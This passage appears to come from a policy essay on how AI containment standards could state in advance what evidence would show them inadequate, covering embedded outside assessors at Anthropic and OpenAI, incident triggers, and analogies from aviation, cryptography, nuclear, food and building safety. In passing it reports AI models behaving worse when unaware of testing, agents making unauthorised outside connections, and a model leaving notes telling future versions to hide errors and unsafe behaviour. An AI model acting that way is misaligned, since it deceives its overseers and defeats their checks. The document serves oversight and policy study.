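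They can do the same for tests by adding a sixth assumption to the standard, that agents behave alike whether or not they think they are being tested. Inspectors would run each important test with and without a line announcing it, and with different stated purposes, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the rate of misbehaviour changed by more than an amount fixed beforehand, nobody could use that test to show the standard was adequate until someone had explained the difference. A model that already recognises the test without the line would show no change, so passing this check would prove little. Fable 5.2 would probably have failed, because its rate of misbehaviour was 34 percent without the line and 7 percent with it.

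## Who gathers the evidence, who decides and what follows

Suppose that in October the monitor outside a developer's training environment records the year's sixth unauthorised action. With 10,000 runs a year and three zones, six actions are enough to presume that the containment standard's promise is false. But the developer owns the monitor, and its staff might not read the records until January. Its lawyers might call the records a trade secret, and there might be nobody outside the company with the authority to declare that the count has reached six. Even after a declaration, the developer can carry on unless the drafters have decided what must happen next, just as the old lifeboat table still applied to the *Titanic* while the Board of Trade considered a revision.

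### Who looks for the evidence

A developer can read its own monitor every day and understands the results better than anyone else. It also has the most to lose from a sixth action, so it may accept weak reassurance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risks of AI automating AI research, partly from a survey of model use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed, among other problems.

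Developers can also choose not to report failures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

A paid auditor has less reason to protect the product and can compare several companies. But the client chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Under New York's hiring law, some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

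An assessor that refuses payment can still depend on the developers it assesses. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI provide it with access and tokens (the units in which developers measure model use), according to METR's *Featured Research*. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The inquiry also relied on a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post on its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

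In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained why access alone does not amount to an audit and objected to claims that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that those findings would influence release decisions.

A regulator with legal powers can demand records without an invitation and order a developer to stop, but it often lacks skilled staff. New York City's inspectors found far fewer possible violations of the hiring law than state auditors did. Many countries also have no regulator with such powers over AI. California's legislature has passed a bill, SB 813, that requires the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models but gives the state until January 2028 to do so.

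In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address rogue AI systems.

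### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation but has access to the developer's staff and internal systems. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to admit such assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" at his company.

The investigation of that attack is a good argument for letting outsiders stay. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious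 incidents, and this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

The companies and the assessors then argued about publication. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects their terms.

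| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
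| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

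Six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted text. So far only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

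OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, said Altman had overpromised and that OpenAI "wants to quietly walk back" the promise.

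OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally. OpenAI is right that no standards exist, but Anthropic had agreed to much wider access a month earlier, so the lack of a common standard cannot fully explain why OpenAI allowed less.

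The rule about informal information can keep evidence needed to test a standard out of Apollo's published findings. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that someone switched the gateway off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers will still not learn about the gateway. Internal messages from that weekend might have shown whether it was off. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, one that would work even if a developer tried to hide something.

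Assessors can at least report such gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, proposes that every assessment disclose who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access they had, what protected the process from interference and who reviewed the result. A reader who knows that nobody saw the gateway's records will not mistake a lack of findings for a good result.

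Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them, which banks cannot do.

Another objection is that the teams are too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His firm sells security services, but he is surely right that six people will leave much unread. How much this matters depends on what the team is asked to show. METR's *Updates* lists an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal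 monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people can therefore refute a claim that monitoring has no vulnerabilities, but even if sixty people found none, that would not prove the claim.

### Declaring a failure and acting on it

For the invented standard, an embedded assessor could read the monitor while a regulator declares the result. The assessor, whose access depends on the developer's goodwill, then never has to order the developer to stop. The regulator only has to check a count, so it needs fewer specialists, but any mistakes in that count will carry over into its declaration. The drafters might write the following timetable.

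| Event | Who acts, and by when | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Third unauthorised action in a year | The developer explains all three to the assessor within 14 days | The assessor reviews the developer's controls |
| Sixth unauthorised action | The assessor reports the count to the regulator and the public within 5 days | Interim rules start at once: half as many runs, and staff approve every outside connection |
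| An agent enters another organisation's systems | The developer tells the assessor, the regulator and the victim within 24 hours | All similar runs stop until the regulator allows them to resume |
| 90 days after a declared failure, with no revised standard | The regulator announces this on day 90 | Developers can no longer cite conformity as evidence of safety |

A review imposes little burden, so the drafters can start one even after what may be a false alarm. But the reviewers can take as long as they like while agents keep getting out. Interim rules limit the harm during that time. They will often be crude because nobody yet knows what went wrong. For example, halving the number of runs does nothing if the problem is a shared disk. But because interim rules burden the developer, they give it a reason to help finish the review.

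Suspension protects outsiders best and burdens the developer most. If a sixth action stopped all training, lawyers would argue over whether each connection counted, and the assessor would be under pressure to find that one of them didn't count. The drafters can therefore reserve suspension for events that are serious and hard to dispute, such as a break-in. They must also make clear that suspension applies to the training runs and not to the standard, because suspending the standard would free the developer from the four controls just when they had turned out to be too weak.

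### When the evidence is missing or old

In Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, an organisation should take a decision D only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf(D | E) is its confidence, given the evidence E, that D is warranted, and τ(D) is a threshold set beforehand. The threshold is higher when a mistake would be worse. If confidence falls short, the organisation can gather more evidence, defer the decision or add other controls. Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 percent accuracy. One has a comparison group and records of when doctors overrode the model, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first can defend a confident decision to keep using it.

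The rule does not settle what to do when evidence is missing, because the answer depends on which decision is D. Suppose a developer's gateway records for March have vanished, leaving confidence too low for either decision. The runs must stop if D is "let the developer continue", but they go on if D is "stop the developer". Whether the gap helps or hurts the developer therefore depends on which side has to prove its case.

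In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulation to make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the tests reveal everything a model can do. Development would halt if an evaluation showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not justify those assumptions. This gives developers a strong reason to keep good records. However, Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well, so their rule would stop a great deal of work that may be harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how bad the harm could be. For unauthorised connections, it may be enough to count a run without records as an unauthorised action. Halting development is easier to defend if the missing evidence concerns whether an agent could break into a hospital.

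Evidence can also be complete but out of date. Srivastava and Sah include "temporal validity" among the properties evidence needs, because modern AI systems keep changing. Drafters therefore have to choose whether a standard stays in force until evidence refutes it or lapses unless someone renews it.

Staying in force gives developers stability and prevents critics from undoing a good standard just by delaying its renewal, but it can also keep a bad standard in place for a very long time. If a developer with 10,000 runs a year has a true rate of 2 unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs, double the promised rate, it will reach six such actions in fewer than 2 percent of years, or about once in 60 years.

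A standard that lapses makes its supporters return with fresh evidence, and how much they must bring is critical. Suppose renewal requires a clean record long enough to support the promised rate, which takes 30,000 runs without an unauthorised action. A developer whose true rate is exactly the promised one would expect three actions in that many runs, and its chance of a clean record is

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

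A developer whose true rate equalled the promised rate would therefore fail 95 percent of the time, even though it had kept its promise. A developer with one tenth of that rate would pass with probability e^(−0.3), or about 74 percent of the time. The rule thus rewards developers who stay well below the limit, but drafters should know that it in effect demands a much lower rate than the one they wrote down. If they ask for less evidence to avoid this, renewal may become a formality, like Chalmers's reviews of the lifeboat table.

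It would be safer for the four controls to stay in force as a minimum, and for only the claim that they are enough to lapse. If the controls lapsed too, a developer that disliked them could get rid of them by blocking renewal. After the deadline, a developer would still need the gateway, but could no longer answer a regulator's questions by pointing out that it conformed to the standard.

### For and against fixed triggers

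Supporters of fixed triggers distrust judgments made after the event, when everyone knows who will lose from an unfavorable verdict. If the drafters set the trigger at six in January, the developer cannot argue in October that six was always within the normal range. A fixed number also protects developers from a regulator that wants to look tough after a newspaper story.

Critics reply that drafters can only write triggers for harms they have thought of. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The containment standard's count would remain at zero despite this alarming behaviour, because no agent connected to an outside computer. To cover such cases, drafters can allow the regulator to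 open a review for any serious reason, listed or not, but not to cancel a trigger that has already fired. If a harmless fault in the recorder turns out to have caused the six recorded connections, the regulator can end the interim rules early and publish its reasons.

Developers can also game a fixed trigger. A developer that already has five unauthorised actions could move its riskiest runs into a pilot project for one friendly customer. A sixth action there would not count, because the containment standard covers only agents in training, and an assessor limited to agreed models and periods might never see those runs. Keeping part of the test secret, such as inspection dates, makes this harder, but the developer must still know the promise and the number of unauthorised actions that would refute it.

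The most serious objection is that triggers punish honest reporting. Suppose a review costs the developer C, someone would discover a concealed action with probability q, and a developer caught concealing one has to undergo the review and pay a penalty F. If the developer cares only about money, it will report the action when

C < q(C + F).

If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, F must be more than nine times C, the cost of the review, but at 50 percent it only has to be more than C. Letting the assessor read the outside monitor directly therefore does more for honesty than a larger fine, because the count no longer depends on what the developer chooses to report. For events that only staff know about, the drafters could promise that a prompt report will lead to a review but never to a penalty.

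### Evidence as a reason to wait

Asking for evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Casper and colleagues point out that opponents of tobacco and fossil fuel regulation used this tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues hear similar arguments about AI, for example from Governor Gavin Newsom, who called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed California's SB 1047. They do not object to evidence, but they think that demanding too much of it leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that companies control much of the information needed to meet such demands. They also note that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

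Casper and colleagues' answer depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about a risk is a reason to pass process rules that would reduce that ignorance. For containment, this would mean requiring the outside monitor before anyone has shown that agents escape, because without it nobody may notice when they do.

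Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticise this position, partly by noting that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it, and neither does its resemblance to what the tobacco industry's defenders said. Strict rules can be serious mistakes too. The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to, since a duty to keep records commits a government to much less than a ban does.

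A falsification condition could become another excuse for delay if people treat a standard as adequate until the condition is met. Drafters can prevent this by pairing the condition with strict interim limits, such as allowing only weak agents to run without staff watching, and saying beforehand what evidence would justify loosening them. Waiting for evidence then hurts the developer more than the public. Stating the condition in advance also makes it harder for opponents to keep asking for more proof, because they have to object to the threshold before the results come in. The interim limits could become permanent if the evidence never arrives, so they also need a way to end.

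### When to relax or remove a requirement

A year without incidents is poor evidence for dropping a control, because the control may be the reason there were none. The developer should instead have to show what happens without the control, in conditions where it would matter.

The requirement to rehearse monthly is easy to test. For a year, a random half of the developer's teams could rehearse every three months while the others continue monthly. An inspector would then call unannounced drills. If the quarterly teams stop all runs within ten minutes as often as the monthly teams, within a margin set in advance, the drafters can relax the requirement.

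The ban on giving agents outside passwords is harder to test, because it matters only if the gateway fails. Testers would have to open the gateway in a sealed copy of the environment and compare the damage agents do with and without imitation passwords. If the agents do as much damage without the passwords, the ban adds nothing in that situation, though it might still help against an attack the testers did not try. Testing Archer's proposal to let ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer lifeboats would similarly have meant asking what would happen to the passengers if the compartments flooded anyway.

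The developer should normally bear the burden of proof here, since it saves the money and outsiders bear most of the risk. But if it always bears the whole burden, drafters can add requirements without having to justify them, and useless ones pile up, as Herley predicted. Drafters should have to state what each new requirement is meant to achieve, name the result that would lead them to drop it, and allow a safe trial. If they have not done so after, say, three years, the burden could pass to them, except where a mistake might be catastrophic. Any relaxation could also lapse unless the developer renews it with fresh evidence, because quarterly rehearsals that are enough for this year's agents may be too rare for next year's.

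## Failure criteria in aviation, cryptography, nuclear power, food and building safety

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relaxed one of its safety rules gradually, and only after seeing evidence. It used to keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed over the ocean. By 2018 it let some of them fly five and a half hours from one. It could do this because it had named a figure, the rate at which engines shut down in flight, for judging whether the longer flights were safe enough.

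Cryptographers have also had a figure of this kind. US nuclear and food inspectors had figures that did not measure the harm the inspectors cared about, and English building officials relied on a test that gave them very little information about how a wall would burn.

### Twin-engine flights far from airports

Regulators call flights that take twin-engine planes far from an airport extended operations, or ETOPS. The danger is that one engine fails and the other fails before the plane can land. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) traces how the limit on flying time to an airport rose from 60 minutes to 75 over the Caribbean in 1977, then to 120 in 1985 and 180 in 1988. The 2007 rule allowed longer times in some parts of the world.

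European regulators turned this danger into a number. According to EASA's *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, modern jets had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes, and ETOPS flights should do no worse. For flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, regulators allotted one hundredth of that, or 3 accidents per billion hours, to cases in which both engines fail for unrelated reasons. For longer distances the target is 1 per billion hours, and EASA estimates the risk as

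p = 2 × C × (T − t) × M × t / T.

Here T is the length of the flight in hours and t is the time needed to reach an airport after an engine stops. C is the rate at which engines shut down in cruise, and M is the rate for the remaining engine, which has to work harder. So 2 × C × (T − t) is the chance that either engine stops, M × t is the chance that the other one stops on the way to the airport, and dividing by T gives the risk per hour. From manufacturers' records, EASA takes C as half the overall shutdown rate and M as twice that rate. With an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, a flight of 20 hours and a diversion of ten, the risk is

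2 × 0.000005 × 10 × 0.00002 × 10 / 20 = 10⁻⁹.

A risk of one in a billion hours is too small to check by counting accidents. But engine shutdowns at this rate, about one per 100,000 engine-hours, are frequent enough to count across a large fleet. If the shutdown rate doubles, the risk of losing both engines rises fourfold, because the formula squares the rate. Most precursors have no such estimate of how often they lead to harm.

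The FAA's *ETOPS reporting requirements* set a limit for the "world fleet", meaning every aircraft with the same airframe and engine, whether or not it flies far from airports. The FAA's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* sets a separate trigger for each airline. Both use an average over the past 12 months.

| Permitted distance from an airport | World-fleet limit (shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours) | Airline's trigger (same unit) |
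|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once all airlines have made the required corrections | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Farther | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An airline must tell the FAA about each shutdown within 96 hours and investigate the cause. If its shutdown rate goes above the trigger, it must search its whole operation for common causes and report within 30 days. Aircraft and engine makers normally report the world-fleet rate every month, and must issue any technical advice airlines need to keep that rate within the limit.

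Before anyone could calculate these rates, the industry had to agree on what a shutdown was. Continental and United complained that the FAA's draft definition would count events in which the crew had not shut the engine down. Under the final definition, an event counts as a shutdown if a pilot briefly cycles the start control, even if the engine then runs normally for the rest of the flight. It does not count if the engine's control system relights the engine without the crew's help. An engine that keeps running without giving the thrust the pilots want does not count either, though the airline must still report it.

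Airlines also worried that a small fleet could exceed the threshold by chance. The FAA gives the example of 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. Together they accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns without exceeding 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten such aircraft exceeds that rate after one shutdown and stays above it for a year. Even if its true rate were exactly 0.01, this would happen in about 52 percent of years. Exceeding the airline trigger of 0.02 would take two shutdowns, which would happen by chance in 17 percent of years. The airline with 100 aircraft would need 15 shutdowns, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1 percent of years. The higher trigger therefore gives small airlines many fewer false alarms, and the remaining ones are tolerable because they lead only to a review.

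The FAA promised never to withdraw an airline's permission solely because of a high shutdown rate. It may withdraw permission, or shorten the permitted distance, if it finds that several shutdowns had a common cause. The draft rule also said that the FAA would review whether an unsafe condition existed if a world fleet exceeded its limit. The FAA deleted that paragraph because it already had the power to issue orders. The pilots' union had asked what would happen if a rate was exceeded. The final rule requires airlines and manufacturers to act, but leaves much of the FAA's own response to its judgement.

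Even so, engines became more reliable. Before 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, while twin-engine ETOPS flights had grown from fewer than 1,000 a month to more than 1,000 a day. The FAA credits design changes and maintenance that companies undertook to stay within the limits. But engines might have improved anyway, and those on aircraft with three or four engines, which had no such limits, improved too. The FAA thinks they benefited from the work on twins, which is plausible, but it has no comparison group that could show whether the limits caused the improvement.

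A major limitation of the shutdown rate is that its formula covers only independent failures. EASA notes that engine-related accidents come mostly from other causes, such as a single fault that disables both engines or a crew's mistake after one has failed. In its rule, the FAA mentions two twin-engine planes that landed without engine power. One took off with too little fuel in 1983, and the crew of the other did not notice a fuel leak in 2001. Counting shutdowns would not have revealed either problem, so the FAA added a requirement for a low-fuel alert.

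A more direct challenge to the formula came in 2018. Several Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines on Boeing 787s had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found many cracked blades. The manufacturer then discovered that some compressor blades vibrate at high thrust and can break as a result. When one engine stops, pilots run the other at high thrust. The formula allows for this extra work only by doubling the ordinary shutdown rate, but with these engines the first failure would make a second much more likely.

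The FAA responded within days of deciding that this was unsafe. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), signed on 12 April, took effect on 17 April without the usual period for public comment and gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. According to Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018), the limit for the affected aircraft fell from 330 minutes to 140. Aircraft with three versions of the engine lost their ETOPS permission altogether. The directive gives the manufacturer's report as its reason and mentions no shutdown rate. The FAA acted because the report contradicted an assumption behind the promise, without waiting for the number of shutdowns to reach a threshold.

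### The cost of attacking SHA-1

In cryptography, a standard can promise that an attack will require at least a certain amount of computation. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, which serves as the file's fingerprint. People sign a document digitally by signing its fingerprint. If a forger can make two documents with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless one is also valid on the other.

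The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the hash function SHA-1 in 1995. Its fingerprints have 160 bits, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible ones, and collisions must exist because there are more files than fingerprints. The promise was that finding one would cost too much. A forger who hashes q files has about q²/2 pairs of files to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰. With q = 2⁸⁰, the expected number of matches is

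(2⁸⁰)² / 2 × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 1/2.

Finding a collision in SHA-1 by brute force takes roughly 2⁸⁰ hashes, so any method that needs far fewer shows that SHA-1 falls short of its promised security. In 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that they estimated would take under 2⁶⁹ hashes, about 2,000 times fewer. They had not found a collision, since they lacked the computing power for even 2⁶⁹ hashes, and nobody had been harmed.

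NIST accepted the calculation anyway. In March 2006, it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to use the stronger SHA-2 family for that purpose after 2010 (NIST, 2022). Researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google announced the first practical collision in February 2017, almost eleven years after NIST's warning (Vumetric, *Goodbye SHA-1*, 2022). If NIST had relied on a clean record, as Chalmers did with casualties, it would presumably have waited for that collision.

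Every correct implementation of SHA-1 computes the same function, so nobody could blame a collision on a failure to comply with the standard, as the payment-card council did after thefts. Anyone who doubts a claimed collision can check it in a few seconds by hashing the two files and comparing the results.

But NIST had not said beforehand what would follow a successful attack, or how soon, and SHA-1's retirement has been very slow. In August 2015, years after the deadline for ending its use in signatures, NIST was still telling agencies to stop using it. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a more damaging attack, and in December 2022 NIST announced that it would end the use of SHA-1 for protecting new data by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first attack. From 2031, products certified with SHA-1 as an approved method will move to a historical list. NIST's *Decision to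 Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) says that the revision will remove SHA-1 from the standard, but that work on it had not started.

Part of the delay was reasonable, because some uses of SHA-1 do not depend on the claim about collisions that the attacks refuted. One is a message authentication code, which combines the message with a secret key so that the recipient can detect tampering. NIST's notices of 2006, 2012 and 2015 all still allowed this use, and the last two also allowed people to verify old signatures. Because the standard had separate claims for separate kinds of attack, NIST could withdraw one and keep the others. A developer whose gateway fails might likewise keep the rule on outside passwords, if the drafters wrote down what each control was meant to achieve.

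### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks many more figures than aviation regulators do for ETOPS. In 2000 it began judging reactors by performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each indicator has thresholds that place the plant in a band from green (best) through white and yellow to red (worst), and a worse colour brings closer inspection. The NRC grades its inspectors' findings in the same four colours, and a red finding normally leads to strong action, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

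On 5 March 2002 (NRC 2002), workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the top of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks in one of the nozzles that pass through the vessel's steel head, and the acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the water. The discovery "took the NRC and industry by surprise" (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*).

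Davis-Besse's indicators seem to have been green until then. They may all have been accurate, since none of them measured whether acid was corroding the head. The plant had to keep its coolant loss below an operating limit, but the leak was too small to exceed it. A green band meant that the things the NRC had chosen to count were in order, and it was easy to take it to mean that the whole plant was.

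The event contradicted a written conclusion that the nuclear industry had reached in 1993. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered whether a leaking nozzle could cause extensive corrosion before anyone noticed, and decided this was unlikely because workers would find the leak first. The NRC agreed. This conclusion resembles the assumptions in the containment standard's table, but it lacks the table's second column, which gives the observation that would contradict each assumption. An inspector could have looked for contradicting evidence at every refuelling by having the head cleaned and examining the bare steel. Counting past cases would not have helped, because only two reactors had suffered this kind of corrosion before, both in 1987.

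The NRC's task force reported on 30 September 2002, a little under seven months after the discovery. It concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed three failures: the owner did not give safety problems enough attention; the NRC, the owner and the industry did not follow up on experience at other plants; and the NRC left available information out of its assessments of the plant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, the task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two of them that November.

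The NRC's indicators are meant to show when an owner has stopped taking care of a plant, and in this case they did not. That is a reason to reconsider the requirements as well as to record a non-conformity, even though the cavity would probably never have formed if the owner had looked after the plant properly. A count of leaks that staff had found but not yet repaired might have revealed the neglect better than another measure of how well the reactor was running.

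### Salmonella in American poultry

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, tests raw poultry for *Salmonella* and limits the share of a plant's samples that may contain it. Samples are plentiful and laboratories agree on how to test them. Contamination fell under these limits, but FSIS acknowledged when it proposed stricter rules in 2024 that there had been no visible drop in illness.

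FSIS can use the limit to check whether a plant conforms, but the limit doesn't include any criteria for judging whether it is itself inadequate. The US government has also set national targets for *Salmonella* illness and missed them, but missing a target did not require anyone to revise the poultry standards. In Codex terms, FSIS had a good method of verification but weak evidence of validation.

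A made-up example shows how contamination can fall without much effect on illness. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 chickens carry *Salmonella*. In 90 of them the bacteria are few or of a mild type, and one such chicken in 1,000 makes somebody ill. The other 10 carry large numbers of a dangerous type, and one in ten of those makes somebody ill. The expected number of illnesses is

90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.09.

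The plant then halves the number of mildly contaminated birds and leaves the number of dangerous ones unchanged. The number of contaminated birds falls by 45 percent, from 100 to 55, but the expected number of illnesses falls by only about 4 percent, to 1.045. The test counts both kinds of bird equally, so a plant has no reason to work on the dangerous ones first.

The illness figures are not decisive either, because people also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pet reptiles. Infections from poultry might have fallen while others rose. Investigators can partly separate the sources by comparing the types of bacteria found in patients and chickens. If FSIS had named in advance the figure it expected to fall, such as illnesses from the types most common in poultry, there would be less to argue about now.

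FSIS did try to measure something closer to the harm. In August 2024 it proposed barring raw chicken and turkey products from sale if they contained more than 10 colony-forming units of *Salmonella* per gram (roughly, 10 living bacteria) or any detectable amount of the most virulent types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. In the example, this rule would have removed the ten dangerous birds and left most of the others on sale.

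FSIS received 7,089 comments, mostly from organised letter campaigns, including 1,415 unique letters (Food Safety Tech's *USDA FSIS Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products*). On 24 April 2025, about three months after comments closed and under a new administration, the agency announced that it was withdrawing the proposal. The official notice, FSIS (2025), dates the withdrawal to 25 April. FSIS (2025) said that the comments warranted more thought and that it would evaluate whether to update the existing standards, but it gave no deadline.

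*FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025), a notice from the chicken industry's trade association, lists FSIS's legal authority to set the proposed *Salmonella* limits among the issues that drew the most comment, for and against. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled in *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* that the department could not close a beef plant merely for failing its *Salmonella* tests, because the bacteria might already have been in the meat when it arrived. An agency can therefore have excellent measurements and still be unable to do much about bad results.

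### Cladding before the Grenfell Tower fire

England's building regulations require outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls". This wording gives no clear way to tell which walls pass, so builders relied on official guidance called Approved Document B. For tall buildings, the guidance accepted outside surfaces rated Class 0. Laboratories gave this rating after heating small samples and measuring how much heat they released and how far flames spread across the face.

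Some cladding panels consist of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin sheets of aluminium. In a small test the metal shields the plastic, so these panels could be sold as Class 0. On a real wall, flames can reach the plastic through the edges or where the metal has melted. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread to such panels and climbed the building, killing 72 people.

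The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes the fire as the culmination of decades of failure by government and the construction industry. Cladding had spread a fire up a block at Knowsley Heights, near Liverpool, in 1991. After a fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999, a House of Commons committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either be entirely non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. In 2001 the government commissioned large tests of several cladding systems, and one with polyethylene-cored panels burned violently. This was validation because the testers built a wall and set fire to it. The result contradicted any claim that Class 0 was enough, but the government did not publish it or withdraw the rating.

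Officials had another chance to review the guidance after six people died in a fire at Lakanal House in London in 2009. The coroner asked for a review in 2013, but officials had not completed one when Grenfell Tower burned four years later. The inquiry found that by 2016 the department responsible knew about the danger of combustible cladding and had failed to act on it.

The inquiry's explanation is mostly about people and institutions. The official in charge of the guidance had too much freedom and too little supervision, and did not pass serious warnings to his superiors. The government wanted fewer regulations, and the inquiry found that this aim dominated the department's thinking so much that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. Some manufacturers also misled the market about how their products had performed in fire tests. Although a written failure criterion would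 not have made any of these people honest or attentive, it might have made the 2001 result harder to ignore, particularly if the rule had also required someone to publish it.

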